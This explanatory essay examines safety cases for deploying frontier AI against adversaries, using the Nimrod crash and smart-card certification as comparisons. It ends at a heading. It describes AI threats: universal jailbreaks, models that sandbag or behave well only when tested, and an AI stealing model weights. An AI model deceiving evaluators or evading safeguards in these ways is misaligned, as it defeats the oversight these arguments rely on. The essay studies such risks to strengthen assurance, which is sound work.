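# Standards of argument for approving high-stakes AI deployment when adversaries are expected

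## What it means to owe an argument before deployment

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft, often because a regulator or buyer will not accept the system without one. Britain adopted the practice in nuclear regulation in 1965. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have been trying to work out what a safety case would look like for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

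The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, whose Defence Standard 00-56 calls for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes it in its plan for research on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses the word "argument". In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the system is safe enough to release, in a form that someone else can challenge. Test results or a checklist of the good practices the developer followed don't provide that explanation on their own.

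How well safety cases work is an open question. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) favour them but concede that industries adopted them because they looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that they help. They also cite the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan as a warning of what can happen when a safety case becomes a paperwork exercise.

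### Claim, argument and evidence

A hypothetical company wants to offer a chemistry assistant to the public through its website. It claims that the assistant cannot guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. Its evidence is that the model failed every exercise in a harmless set, which chemists wrote to be no harder than the hardest step of the real work. On its own, this result shows only that the model failed some chemistry exercises. To support its claim, the company also has to argue that nobody can make the agent without completing the hardest step, and that a model that fails the exercises will be no help with that step.

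A reviewer could accept every one of those results and still reject the case. The testers may have prompted the model poorly, so that a determined user would get further, or a second route may avoid the hard step altogether. Safety engineers call specific reasons for doubt like these defeaters, and a good reviewer looks for them. The case also covers only the assistant on the company's own website. If the company later publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run the model and train it further on chemistry, and the old case no longer applies.

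Real cases have many layers of claims, so engineers draw them as diagrams, mostly in one of two notations. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the first, GSN. A GSN diagram shows the main claim at the top as a "goal", with lines leading down to the smaller claims that support it and the evidence at the bottom. The second, CAE, comes from the British safety consultancy Adelard, whose *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as any statement that a reader can judge true or false. Its examples range from the adequate safety of a system during shutdown to "Unit testing is complete".

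The two schools use the word "argument" differently. In GSN it means the whole connected series of claims, while in CAE it means a single link, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe as a rule bridging what we know and what we want to show. The choice of notation doesn't matter very much. AISI's researchers expect that, however neat the diagram, the crucial details of an AI safety case will depend on scientific debate about what particular experiments showed.

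### Which deployments are consequential

Safety cases are proposed for consequential deployments, not for every chatbot. The first criterion is how much harm a deployment could lead to. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) are concerned with catastrophes on the order of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues use a higher threshold of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and also include serious disruption of the social and political order.

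A model does harm only in some setting, so whether its developer owes an argument before deployment depends on more than the model's size. It also depends on who can use the model, what tools and networks it can reach, and whether the developer can withdraw it. A company can switch off a service on its own servers but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Clymer and colleagues explicitly count use inside the developer's own company as deployment too, such as putting a powerful model to work on machine-learning research or testing a model in a less secure environment than before. Customers don't use the system in either case, but a model that writes the company's code and works on its servers may have easier access to something dangerous than one that answers questions from the public. One threat on their illustrative list is an AI system that breaks into the laboratory's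 servers and steals the weights of a more powerful model.

Some safety engineers think that asking for the argument just before deployment is too late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers borrowed the name of the safety case and left out much of the practice. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, which the final tests confirm but can't replace. In their view, the AI version too often amounts to saying that the developer looked for problems in the finished model and found none. That risks what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision already made. The criticism is a little harsh on Buhl and colleagues, who describe the safety case as a living document that starts in development and continues after release, but it seems a fair description of where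 AI researchers have put their effort.

This advice is also harder to follow than it sounds. As Lee and colleagues point out, developers train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. They don't design its abilities part by part, so although they can record some design decisions, such as which data to leave out of training, much of what a reviewer wants to know will only come from tests.

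### Burden, risk, confidence and authority

Two people can agree on what a safety case is and still disagree about whether to deploy a given model. Usually they answer one of four questions differently, and it helps to consider the questions separately.

In a safety case, the developer carries the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues write that reviewers should presume the system unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Under other arrangements, a regulator specifies tests and the developer has met its obligation once it runs them, or an authority has to show danger before it can stop a deployment. If nobody knows whether a model can help with a weapon, the developer can't deploy it under the first arrangement but may well be able to under the others. Clymer and colleagues would keep the burden on the developer and also pay outside experts to write an opposing "risk case".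 Feakins and colleagues object that the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace the safety case, and that the Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected it.

How much risk is acceptable is a separate question. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a limit of one in ten million per year on the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible limit on the chance of catastrophe over the whole deployment. Both numbers are illustrations that nobody has defended as the right limit, but for a one-year deployment the second is ten thousand times the first. Many industries use bands instead of a single limit. Risk above one level is unacceptable, risk below a second, lower level needs no further work, and the operator must bring risk between the two as low as reasonably practicable. Others set a standard by comparison, such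 as when a maker of driverless cars commits to being at least as safe as a human driver.

Another question is how sure one must be that the risk is below the limit. People often confuse this with the previous question, but a calculation shows the difference. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests, each drawn independently and at random from a large pool, and the model refuses every one. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is just under 0.1%. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of refusing every request, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. (Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same 95% bound.) Claiming the same 0.1% bound with 50% confidence would take roughly 700 clean trials, while 99% confidence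 would take about 4,600.

By the same arithmetic, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to establish Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million per year at 95% confidence by observation alone. Limits this low therefore need an argument. The developer has to reason from things it can test to the thing it cannot, and no one can be more confident in the conclusion than in that reasoning.

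Buhl and colleagues describe a developer who writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company who checks it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator. One body may fill more than one role. When a company regulates itself, it can fill all three roles internally, and the people who know the system best also benefit from its approval. Giving the decision to a regulator reduces this conflict of interest, but the regulator depends on the developer for most of its information, and reviewing an argument takes judgement, which leaves more room for favours than checking compliance with a rule. Whoever decides also accepts the residual risk (what remains after every safeguard), mostly on behalf of people who never saw the case.

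### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types, which they introduce with four reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond. He might be an infant, he might be in jail, or he might be someone who does not steal. The fourth reason is that the head of the security firm assures us the diamond is safe.

The developer can argue inability, meaning that the system could not do the harm even if it tried or someone asked it to. To support this argument, a red team, people whose job is to make the system fail, first lists the ways users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained them. The team then writes proxy tasks, safe exercises that a model would have to manage before it could manage the real thing. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, meaning extra training on worked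 examples of how to do them. Fine-tuning is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, and the developer has to argue that this effort was good enough. It also has to argue that the model will not pick up the ability after release, and that the red team was about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies.

That last step is shaky, since outsiders keep inventing software to wrap around a model and make it more capable. Clymer and colleagues propose adding a margin of safety by showing that the model also fails at much easier versions of the task. They rate capability testing as strong evidence and fairly practical, but expect models to eventually become too capable for this argument to work. They think a model that could do half of the world's paid thinking work would almost certainly have some of the dangerous abilities. Developers therefore set capability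 thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards.

Once a system is capable of the harm, a developer can argue that barriers around it prevent or limit the damage. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument, though "safeguards argument" is a plainer name. The barriers might be filters on the model's output, monitoring, or isolation from the internet. The developer assumes that some users and some models will follow the best strategy available to them for causing harm, and has a red team show that even this strategy fails. The developer also needs to keep the weights secure, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the barriers.

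In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model is able to cause the harm but reliably won't, even when nothing stops it. To support this, the developer tests the model's behaviour in a wide range of circumstances and argues that the good behaviour will carry over to real use. Clymer and colleagues think this will take fundamental advances in research, mainly because a model could behave well while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. Their distinction between this type and the previous one is a bit unclear, because they count a model's own resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get it to answer what it should refuse) under trustworthiness, while developers commonly list training a model to refuse among their safeguards.

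In a deference argument, evaluators rely on another AI system's word that the system under review is safe. They would first need a trustworthiness argument for the AI adviser. Clymer and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that no existing system was close to credible enough for this role. They expected developers to need deference last, after arguments from inability, control and trustworthiness. Later that year, Buhl and colleagues judged that only inability arguments, which claim that a system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, had reasonably well-established methods. The methods are therefore less developed for the arguments that more dangerous systems would need.

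### What an attacker does to a test result

The failure rate from the 3,000 clean trials, below 0.1%, is useful for estimating harm from accidents. An operator can multiply it by the expected number of uses and the harm per failure to get a rough upper estimate of the total. This works because accidents aren't caused by someone who has studied the system for weaknesses.

An attacker usually needs one success and can keep trying. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, right at the edge of what the testers could rule out, and one person makes 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. So the attacker gets through about 63% of the time, against a model that passed its test without a single failure. Given 3,000 attempts, as many as the testers made, the figure is 95%. More testing does help, but it is expensive:

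| Clean random trials | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Attacker's chance with 1,000 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | above about 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | above about 0.1% | about 63% |
| 30,000 | above about 0.01% | about 10% |
| 300,000 | above about 0.001% | about 1% |

Even these figures overstate how much the test shows, because they assume that the attacker draws requests at random from the same pool as the testers. An adaptive adversary reads each refusal, changes the wording, keeps whatever got a little further and tries again. The testers measured the share of requests in their pool that make the model fail, but the attacker cares whether any request makes it fail and how long it takes to find one.

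The failure rate on random requests can be completely different from an attacker's success rate. If one request in a billion contains a phrase that unlocks the model, testers running 3,000 random trials have about three chances in a million of finding it. An attacker who works out the phrase succeeds every time and can post it online for everyone else. If the phrase works across a wide range of forbidden requests, it is a universal jailbreak. The 63% assumes an attacker who tries requests at random, so it does not bound the risk from one who searches deliberately.

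Clymer and colleagues point out that a test misleads when evaluators put less work into finding jailbreaks than users collectively do after release. This is nearly certain to happen with a popular product. A red team's failure to break a system therefore needs its own supporting argument. AISI treats such a failure as evidence only when there are also positive reasons to think that the team was capable and had a real incentive to succeed. Even then, the developer learns only that people with that much skill, time and access did not break the system. To claim that the system is safe, the developer also needs a threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what resources and by what route, and a reason to think that real attackers are no better placed than the red team was. Smart card evaluators have long graded attackers by their resources in roughly this way.

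When the possible adversary is the model, its test results may be misleading. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when someone is testing it, might behave well only during the test. It might also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, 3,000 clean trials provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent ones would, because the model's recognition of the test could explain all of them. Clymer and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning to check for hidden abilities, since it is hard for a model to keep failing a task while the developer trains it to succeed. They add that a sufficiently advanced model might be able to resist even this training.

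Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, concludes that safety engineering may be the wrong field to imitate. Airliners and reactors are difficult because engineers have to manage a huge number of parts, though they understand the parts and can test them. He argues that the risks AI companies want to address with safety cases are all adversarial, coming from people or from the AI systems themselves. The system around the model may be fairly simple, but nobody can see into the model. He thinks computer security is not a much better guide, because it is also mostly about managing complexity.

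"All" seems about right for the catastrophic risks, but it is too strong if it covers every harm an AI system can do. When a hospital model produces a plausible but wrong answer, that is an ordinary accident, and Habli and colleagues worry that the writing on frontier AI neglects such harms. Safety cases also have a thin track record against attackers. *Security assurance cases* (2021), a review of 51 academic papers on cases written for security, found plenty of material on why such cases matter but little concrete help in building and maintaining them. The methods also still lacked validation.

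Critics of Shlegeris's view have answered that the comparison with aircraft is useful because AI compares so badly. They argue that if nobody can write a convincing case for a powerful model, people should know that before anyone deploys it. They see this as a gap in current research that further work might close. Shlegeris accepted part of this. A developer that could show that its model was not an adversary would not have to analyse it as one. But no one yet knows how to make this trustworthiness argument for a very capable model, and it would not address the risk from people trying to misuse the system.

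## The Nimrod aircraft: an approved safety case that missed the fatal hazard

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, an independent adviser and the Ministry of Defence had all signed off the Nimrod fleet's safety case. It included the hazard that most probably destroyed the aircraft, numbered H73, which the ministry's team had classed as "Tolerable".

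No enemy was involved in the fire. The safety case only had to identify the hazards of an old aircraft that engineers could walk around and inspect, which is much easier than anticipating an attacker.

### How Britain came to use safety cases

Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, in 1965, a decision Habli and colleagues trace to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. In most other industries, officials wrote detailed rules after each accident and could not keep them up to date with the technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set general goals and let employers work out how to meet them. The Act did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries widely adopted them to show that they complied, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*.

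The offshore oil industry also adopted safety cases after a disaster. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's recommendations from the public inquiry led to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992. Cullen thought that an operator should use the safety case to demonstrate safety to itself and keep discussing it with the regulator afterwards.

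The Ministry of Defence set out its own requirements in Defence Standard 00-56, and regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in 2001. XV230 had been in service since 1969.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires an operator to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), not to remove them all. The usual test comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner who died when an underground roadway collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and the employer has to show this.

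An imaginary fleet has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that would kill a crew of 14. Over ten more years of service, the expected number of deaths is 14 × 0.001 × 10, or 0.14. A suppression system that put out nine in ten such fires would save 0.126 lives on average. If the operator values each life at £2 million, the system is worth about £250,000. The law sets no number for "gross" disproportion, but if the operator draws the line at five times the benefit, it has to fit the system at any price up to about £1.26 million. If the system cost £1 million, the operator could refuse it under an ordinary cost-benefit test but not under the gross-disproportion test.

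The answer depends heavily on the 1 in 1,000 figure. If the analysts wrongly put the chance at 1 in a million, the same system seems to be worth only about £250, and the operator can refuse almost any safety measure. The test gives no protection against a hazard that the analysts have missed or badly underestimated.

Even people who deal with fatal accidents disagree about what ALARP requires. The coroner at the inquest into the XV230 deaths recommended grounding the fleet until the ministry had made certain repairs. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), thought the coroner had misunderstood the term.

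### The fuel, the hot duct and the safety case

The danger built up over twenty years. In about 1969 the original manufacturer ran a hot-air pipe, the cross-feed duct, through the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment low in the fuselage. The manufacturer's successor, British Aerospace, connected an extra air-conditioning unit to the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. During refuelling on XV230's last flight, fuel probably overflowed through a valve just ahead of the bay, ran back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped in through the joints and touched the duct, which could reach 400 degrees. The crew could not get to the fire, and the bay had no automatic system to put it out.

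In this sequence every part worked as designed. The valve released excess fuel and the duct carried hot air. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft had failed. An engineer who considered only how each part might break on its own could therefore have missed the hazard. Finding it meant looking at the whole area and asking where escaping fuel would go.

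Most of the wreckage disappeared, so some doubt about the cause remains. The military board of inquiry gave equal weight to a leaking fuel coupling, while Haddon-Cave found the overflow more likely on later evidence. When the review appeared, BAE Systems, the company that British Aerospace had become, responded that nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true, but it is not much of a defence of the safety case, whose errors anyone could have checked against the aircraft:

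| Claim in the safety case | What was true of the fleet |
|---|---|
| The bay has a system to detect and suppress fire | The bay had neither |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation keeps the outside of the hot pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

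If the claimed leak rate applied to a whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly 30 million hours a year to produce 30 leaks, which would require more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously.

The false claim about fire suppression probably did the most harm, because a reader who believed it had less reason to ask how a fire might start. A maintainer could have corrected it in a minute. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Anyone who wanted to read all of it had to use a single computer terminal at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

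### How three organisations signed it off

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work, and the ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes their roles.

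BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, the company offered only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that it had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards remained.

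QinetiQ sent someone it had not adequately briefed to the critical meeting. It asked no intelligent questions at the handover meetings and later signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. The ministry's team had delegated the project to a relatively junior person with too little supervision. The team did not read the reports carefully either, and it never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. After signing, the team classified the outstanding hazards itself and marked H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the work was still under way, a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The review says this warning should have alerted people.

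On paper, the Nimrod safety case had passed three checks. If three reviewers each independently catch 80% of errors, they will all miss a given error less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But if the later reviewers rely on the first instead of checking for themselves, the chance of missing it stays at 20%, however many there are.

Haddon-Cave blamed named individuals at all three organisations, and also the conditions in which the ministry's team worked. Its parent organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years while going through repeated reorganisations. Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that Haddon-Cave's review had no statutory powers and sat in ministry premises with some staff on loan from the ministry, but he thinks its conclusions leave no doubt about its independence. The findings against the ministry support his view.

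### What the review concluded about safety cases

The review found that most of these failures stemmed from the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork because they thought they were writing down what they already knew.

The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed. For part of those 30 years the fleet flew without the permanent refuelling equipment. The aircraft were also getting older, and the RAF had begun to use them much more heavily in the late 1990s. The Military Aviation Authority lists three earlier Nimrod losses, including one aircraft that its crew had to ditch in the sea because they could not put out a fire.

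Haddon-Cave thought the trouble went well beyond one aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, he repeated the twelve shortcomings he had found in military safety cases generally (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Consultants who had never visited the aircraft wrote enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was good. He was also wary of GSN diagrams, having seen some that were yards long.

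These problems were known before 2009. Lord Cullen had heard similar evidence at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, several years before the Nimrod case was complete. One former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of finding out what happened on the ground. In 2008, Tim Kelly, a safety case researcher at the University of York, described an "apologetic safety case", in which engineers finish the design and then patch together whatever argument they can. (Feakins and colleagues make much the same complaint about AI safety cases.) The Nimrod was an extreme example, since its safety case came more than three decades after its design.

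Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when properly used. He proposed to bring them in-house, shorten them, give maintainers and aircrew a major role in writing them, and rename them "risk cases". The new name was meant to remind people to manage risk rather than assume safety. He also wanted to define a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

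The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review*, including a new approach to safety cases, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009). But it did not adopt risk cases. The Military Aviation Authority, which the government created in response to the review, still uses the term "safety case" and the definition from Defence Standard 00-56.

It also departed from Haddon-Cave's plan for the regulator to own the risk case for each aircraft. Under the present rules, a named person on the operating side owns the case, and the regulator is a separate part of the ministry, so that nobody both prepares the argument and declares it acceptable. This seems better than having the regulator assess its own work.

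The name "risk case" would probably have changed little, since BAE Systems could have left 40% of the hazards open in a risk case too. Haddon-Cave's risk case is also quite different from the opposing case that Clymer and colleagues propose for AI, because it was still a single document meant to confirm that the risks were under control. The ministry's decision not to adopt the risk case is therefore weak evidence against commissioning an opposing case.

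### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) identifies Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. She objects that arguing for a system's safety invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. Even an honest engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways the system could hurt someone.

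Haddon-Cave similarly concluded from the Nimrod evidence that military safety cases were self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have been examining what might make it unsafe. A GSN diagram can encourage this, since people write the conclusion at the top before filling in anything below it.

Still, confirmation bias explains only part of what went wrong. It fits the "safe anyway" assumption well, but signing off reports without reading them is negligence. An organisation that did this would probably have done Leveson's kind of analysis badly too.

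One reply to her is to keep the argument but make its writers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a method for this called eliminative argumentation. They argue that confidence in a claim should grow as people eliminate defeaters, and that collecting supporting evidence is no substitute. A defeater can be a reason to doubt the claim itself, the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim.

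Suppose the Nimrod team had claimed that a fire in the bay would go out before it destroyed the aircraft, and had cited the fleet's records as evidence of a suppression system. A critic could raise three doubts. The first is that the claim is false because leaking fuel would keep feeding the fire. The second is that the records are wrong and there is no suppression system. The third is that the system works on the ground but not in flight. If the team can answer only the first and third, the method writes the result as 2|3. This is a count of the doubts removed, not a probability of 67%, and the remaining doubt, that the system does not exist, would defeat the claim completely.

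Assurance 2.0, from Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International, is more demanding. It calls for an argument so thorough that no credible new information would overturn it. Whoever writes the argument must record the defeaters they considered and how they answered them, and justify accepting any remaining doubts. They must also consider whether each piece of evidence distinguishes between the claim and its opposite. By that test, 30 years without a fatal fire in the bay is weak evidence of safety. If the true rate for the fleet were one such fire every 40 years, the chance of 30 years without one would still be about 47%. The record would be only about twice as likely if the hazard did not exist.

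Both methods make it harder to hide a doubt, but only after somebody has raised it. Nimrod crews and maintainers knew from experience that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling and get back into the fuselage further aft. The people who wrote the safety case did not ask them. If the same people had drawn up a list of defeaters among themselves, they might well have left this hazard out.

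This is why independent challenge matters so much. Kelly says that a safety case regime needs people skilled at criticising arguments as well as building them, and that organisations tend to neglect the critics. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser in name, but it had no reviewer who read the documents, talked to the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, and had some reason to want to find a mistake. AISI sets much the same condition for red teams.

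### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed the use of safety cases across several industries and cite studies, including Leveson's, that found a lack of evidence for their effectiveness as a regulatory tool. Habli and colleagues concede much the same point.

*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends the offshore regime against Leveson's criticism. Wilkinson says one of her statements about oil and gas is unsubstantiated and contradicts published data, for example from the North Sea. He also complains that she gives too much space to the Nimrod. He concludes that she has shown the limits of safety cases but hasn't shown that they don't work. That is a reasonable conclusion to draw from one notorious failure, but it leaves open whether safety cases work.

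Evidence about the quality of safety cases is easier to find, and it is mixed at best. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has reviewed many safety cases as a regulator. In the poor ones it found assertions instead of reasoned argument, unidentified major hazards, and weak treatment of software and human error. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors. Regulators evidently take the lesson seriously, but a better safety case is useful only if someone acts on its findings.

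The Nimrod accident is sometimes used to support safety cases, but it is a better argument for careful hazard analysis than for writing that analysis up as a safety case. Haddon-Cave concluded that a team that had prepared the safety case with proper skill and care would have found the fire hazard and dealt with it, and that XV230 would not have been lost. He was probably right, because the errors were easy to check, but a competent hazard analysis of any kind might also have found the hazard.

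Accident statistics are unlikely to show soon whether safety cases prevent disasters. An industry that suffers one major disaster every 20 years on average has about a 37% chance of getting through the next 20 years without one, even if its new rules do nothing. Industries also tend to adopt safety cases just after a disaster, when they also bring in new equipment, new managers and stricter inspectors, so it would be hard to tell which change had caused any improvement.

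## Smart cards: certifying a product against a defined attacker

A smart card is a plastic card containing a small computer, such as a bank card or an electronic identity card. The computer holds secret keys that prove the card is genuine, and anyone who extracts them can copy the card. Thieves can steal the card, and sometimes its owner has a reason to attack it too. A chip maker therefore has to argue that its product will withstand deliberate attacks, whereas the Nimrod's engineers only had to think about accidents.

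No chip withstands every attacker, so the industry certifies chips against an attacker of a stated strength. It uses the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The European Union based its first cybersecurity certification scheme on this standard (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026).

### From security target to certificate

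The developer first writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should withstand and the security requirements it must meet. An independent laboratory, which the developer normally pays, then checks the design and attacks the product. A national certifier, such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

Vulnerability analysis, the part of the evaluation that deals with attackers, has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the lowest level, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and test the likely ones. At higher levels, they study the design more thoroughly and assume a stronger attacker. CENELEC's *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for secure chips, equates AVA_VAN.4 with "moderate" attack potential and AVA_VAN.5 with "high".

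### Scoring an attack

Attack potential measures how much effort an attack takes. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the scoring tables for smart cards in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Evaluators score each attack once for the person who works out how to do it and again for someone else who repeats it from written instructions, then add the two scores.

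| Factor | Points for working out the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0, under a day 1, under a week 2, under a month 3, over a month 5 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 5, several kinds of expert 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 4, critical 6 | 0, 2, 3, 5 |
| Access, in number of samples | Under 10: 0, under 30: 1, under 100: 2, over 100: 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
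| Equipment | None 0, standard 1, specialised 3, bespoke 5, several bespoke 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |

Information is "restricted" if the developer shares it only under a confidentiality agreement. An instrument is "standard" if it costs up to €10,000, "specialised" up to €200,000 and "bespoke" above that. The full tables also have a few higher scores, including for secrets that only a handful of people know.

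Suppose a city issues travel cards, each with its own secret key, and an evaluator finds a way to recover a card's key by measuring the chip's electrical activity. The work takes her three weeks (3 points) and requires an expert's skills (5). She needs a manual that the chip maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement (2), uses up five cards (0) and measures them with a €60,000 oscilloscope (3). Working out the attack scores 13 points.

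A proficient technician (2) could follow her instructions in an afternoon (3), with one card (0), no secret information (0) and a similar oscilloscope (4). Repeating the attack scores 9, which brings the total to 22. The evaluator looks this up in a second table:

| Score of the easiest attack | Attackers the product resists | Level it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
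| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 and above | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The travel card could meet AVA_VAN.3 but would fail at AVA_VAN.5. To reach the higher level, the developer has to make the attack harder. It might redesign the chip to destroy its key when it detects tampering, so that the attack works on only about one card in 50. That adds 2 points for working out the attack and 4 for repeating it. If working out the attack now also takes more than a month (2 more points) and repeating it takes several days (1 more), the total reaches 31 and the card passes.

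The result would be very different if every card in the city held the same key. Whoever broke one card would have the key to all of them, so evaluators would award no points for repeating the attack. The original card would score 13 and get no rating, and even the redesigned card would score only 17. These lower scores seem right, because one successful attack would compromise the whole system.

The scores are rough. They are neither probabilities nor costs, and choosing between "proficient" and "expert" takes judgement. But to assign a score, evaluators must say what kind of attacker they have in mind. Time is only one of the five factors, although some AI developers cite red-team hours as a measure of how well their safeguards hold.

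Adding the two scores also makes a published attack look harder than it is. On the redesigned card, 17 of the 31 points are for working out the attack. Once somebody posts the instructions online, everyone else only has to repeat it, which scores 14 points. ENISA's method partly allows for this in later evaluations. After a date that the certifiers set, evaluators stop giving points for the time and expertise spent inventing a new type of attack. A product's score can therefore fall over the years even if the product hasn't changed.

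### What a certificate covers

ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, and between one and three for a product built on an already certified chip. Because their time is limited, evaluators don't have to finish every attack. If they recover part of a key, they can estimate how long it would take to recover the rest.

The developer can also give the evaluators an advantage over real attackers by supplying special samples, such as chips with a known key or with some protections switched off. The evaluators then score the attack without the samples and again with them, adding at most 9 points for their use, and normally take the lower total. This is a sensible way to make up for a short test, because an outsider who can't get such samples may spend longer on the attack.

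The certifier claims only that a competent laboratory spent a few months attacking one version of the product, set up as its manual prescribes, with the methods known at the time, and found no attack that scored below a stated total. This is good evidence that no such attack exists only if the laboratory would probably have found one if it existed. The same is true when a red team fails to break an AI system.

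The claim doesn't cover attackers above the chosen level. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators needn't test whether such attackers could exploit a weakness. The claim also excludes some easy methods of attack. Teaching slides from TU Graz (2024) note that evaluators work on a product with a defined configuration and defined user behaviour, while a real attacker can send the user a phishing email or break into the factory.

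Part of a score can also depend on secrecy. An attack that needs "critical" information scores 6 points more than one that needs only public information. But the developer loses those points if someone leaks the information or works it out by watching the chip.

### EUCLEAK: fourteen years of certificates

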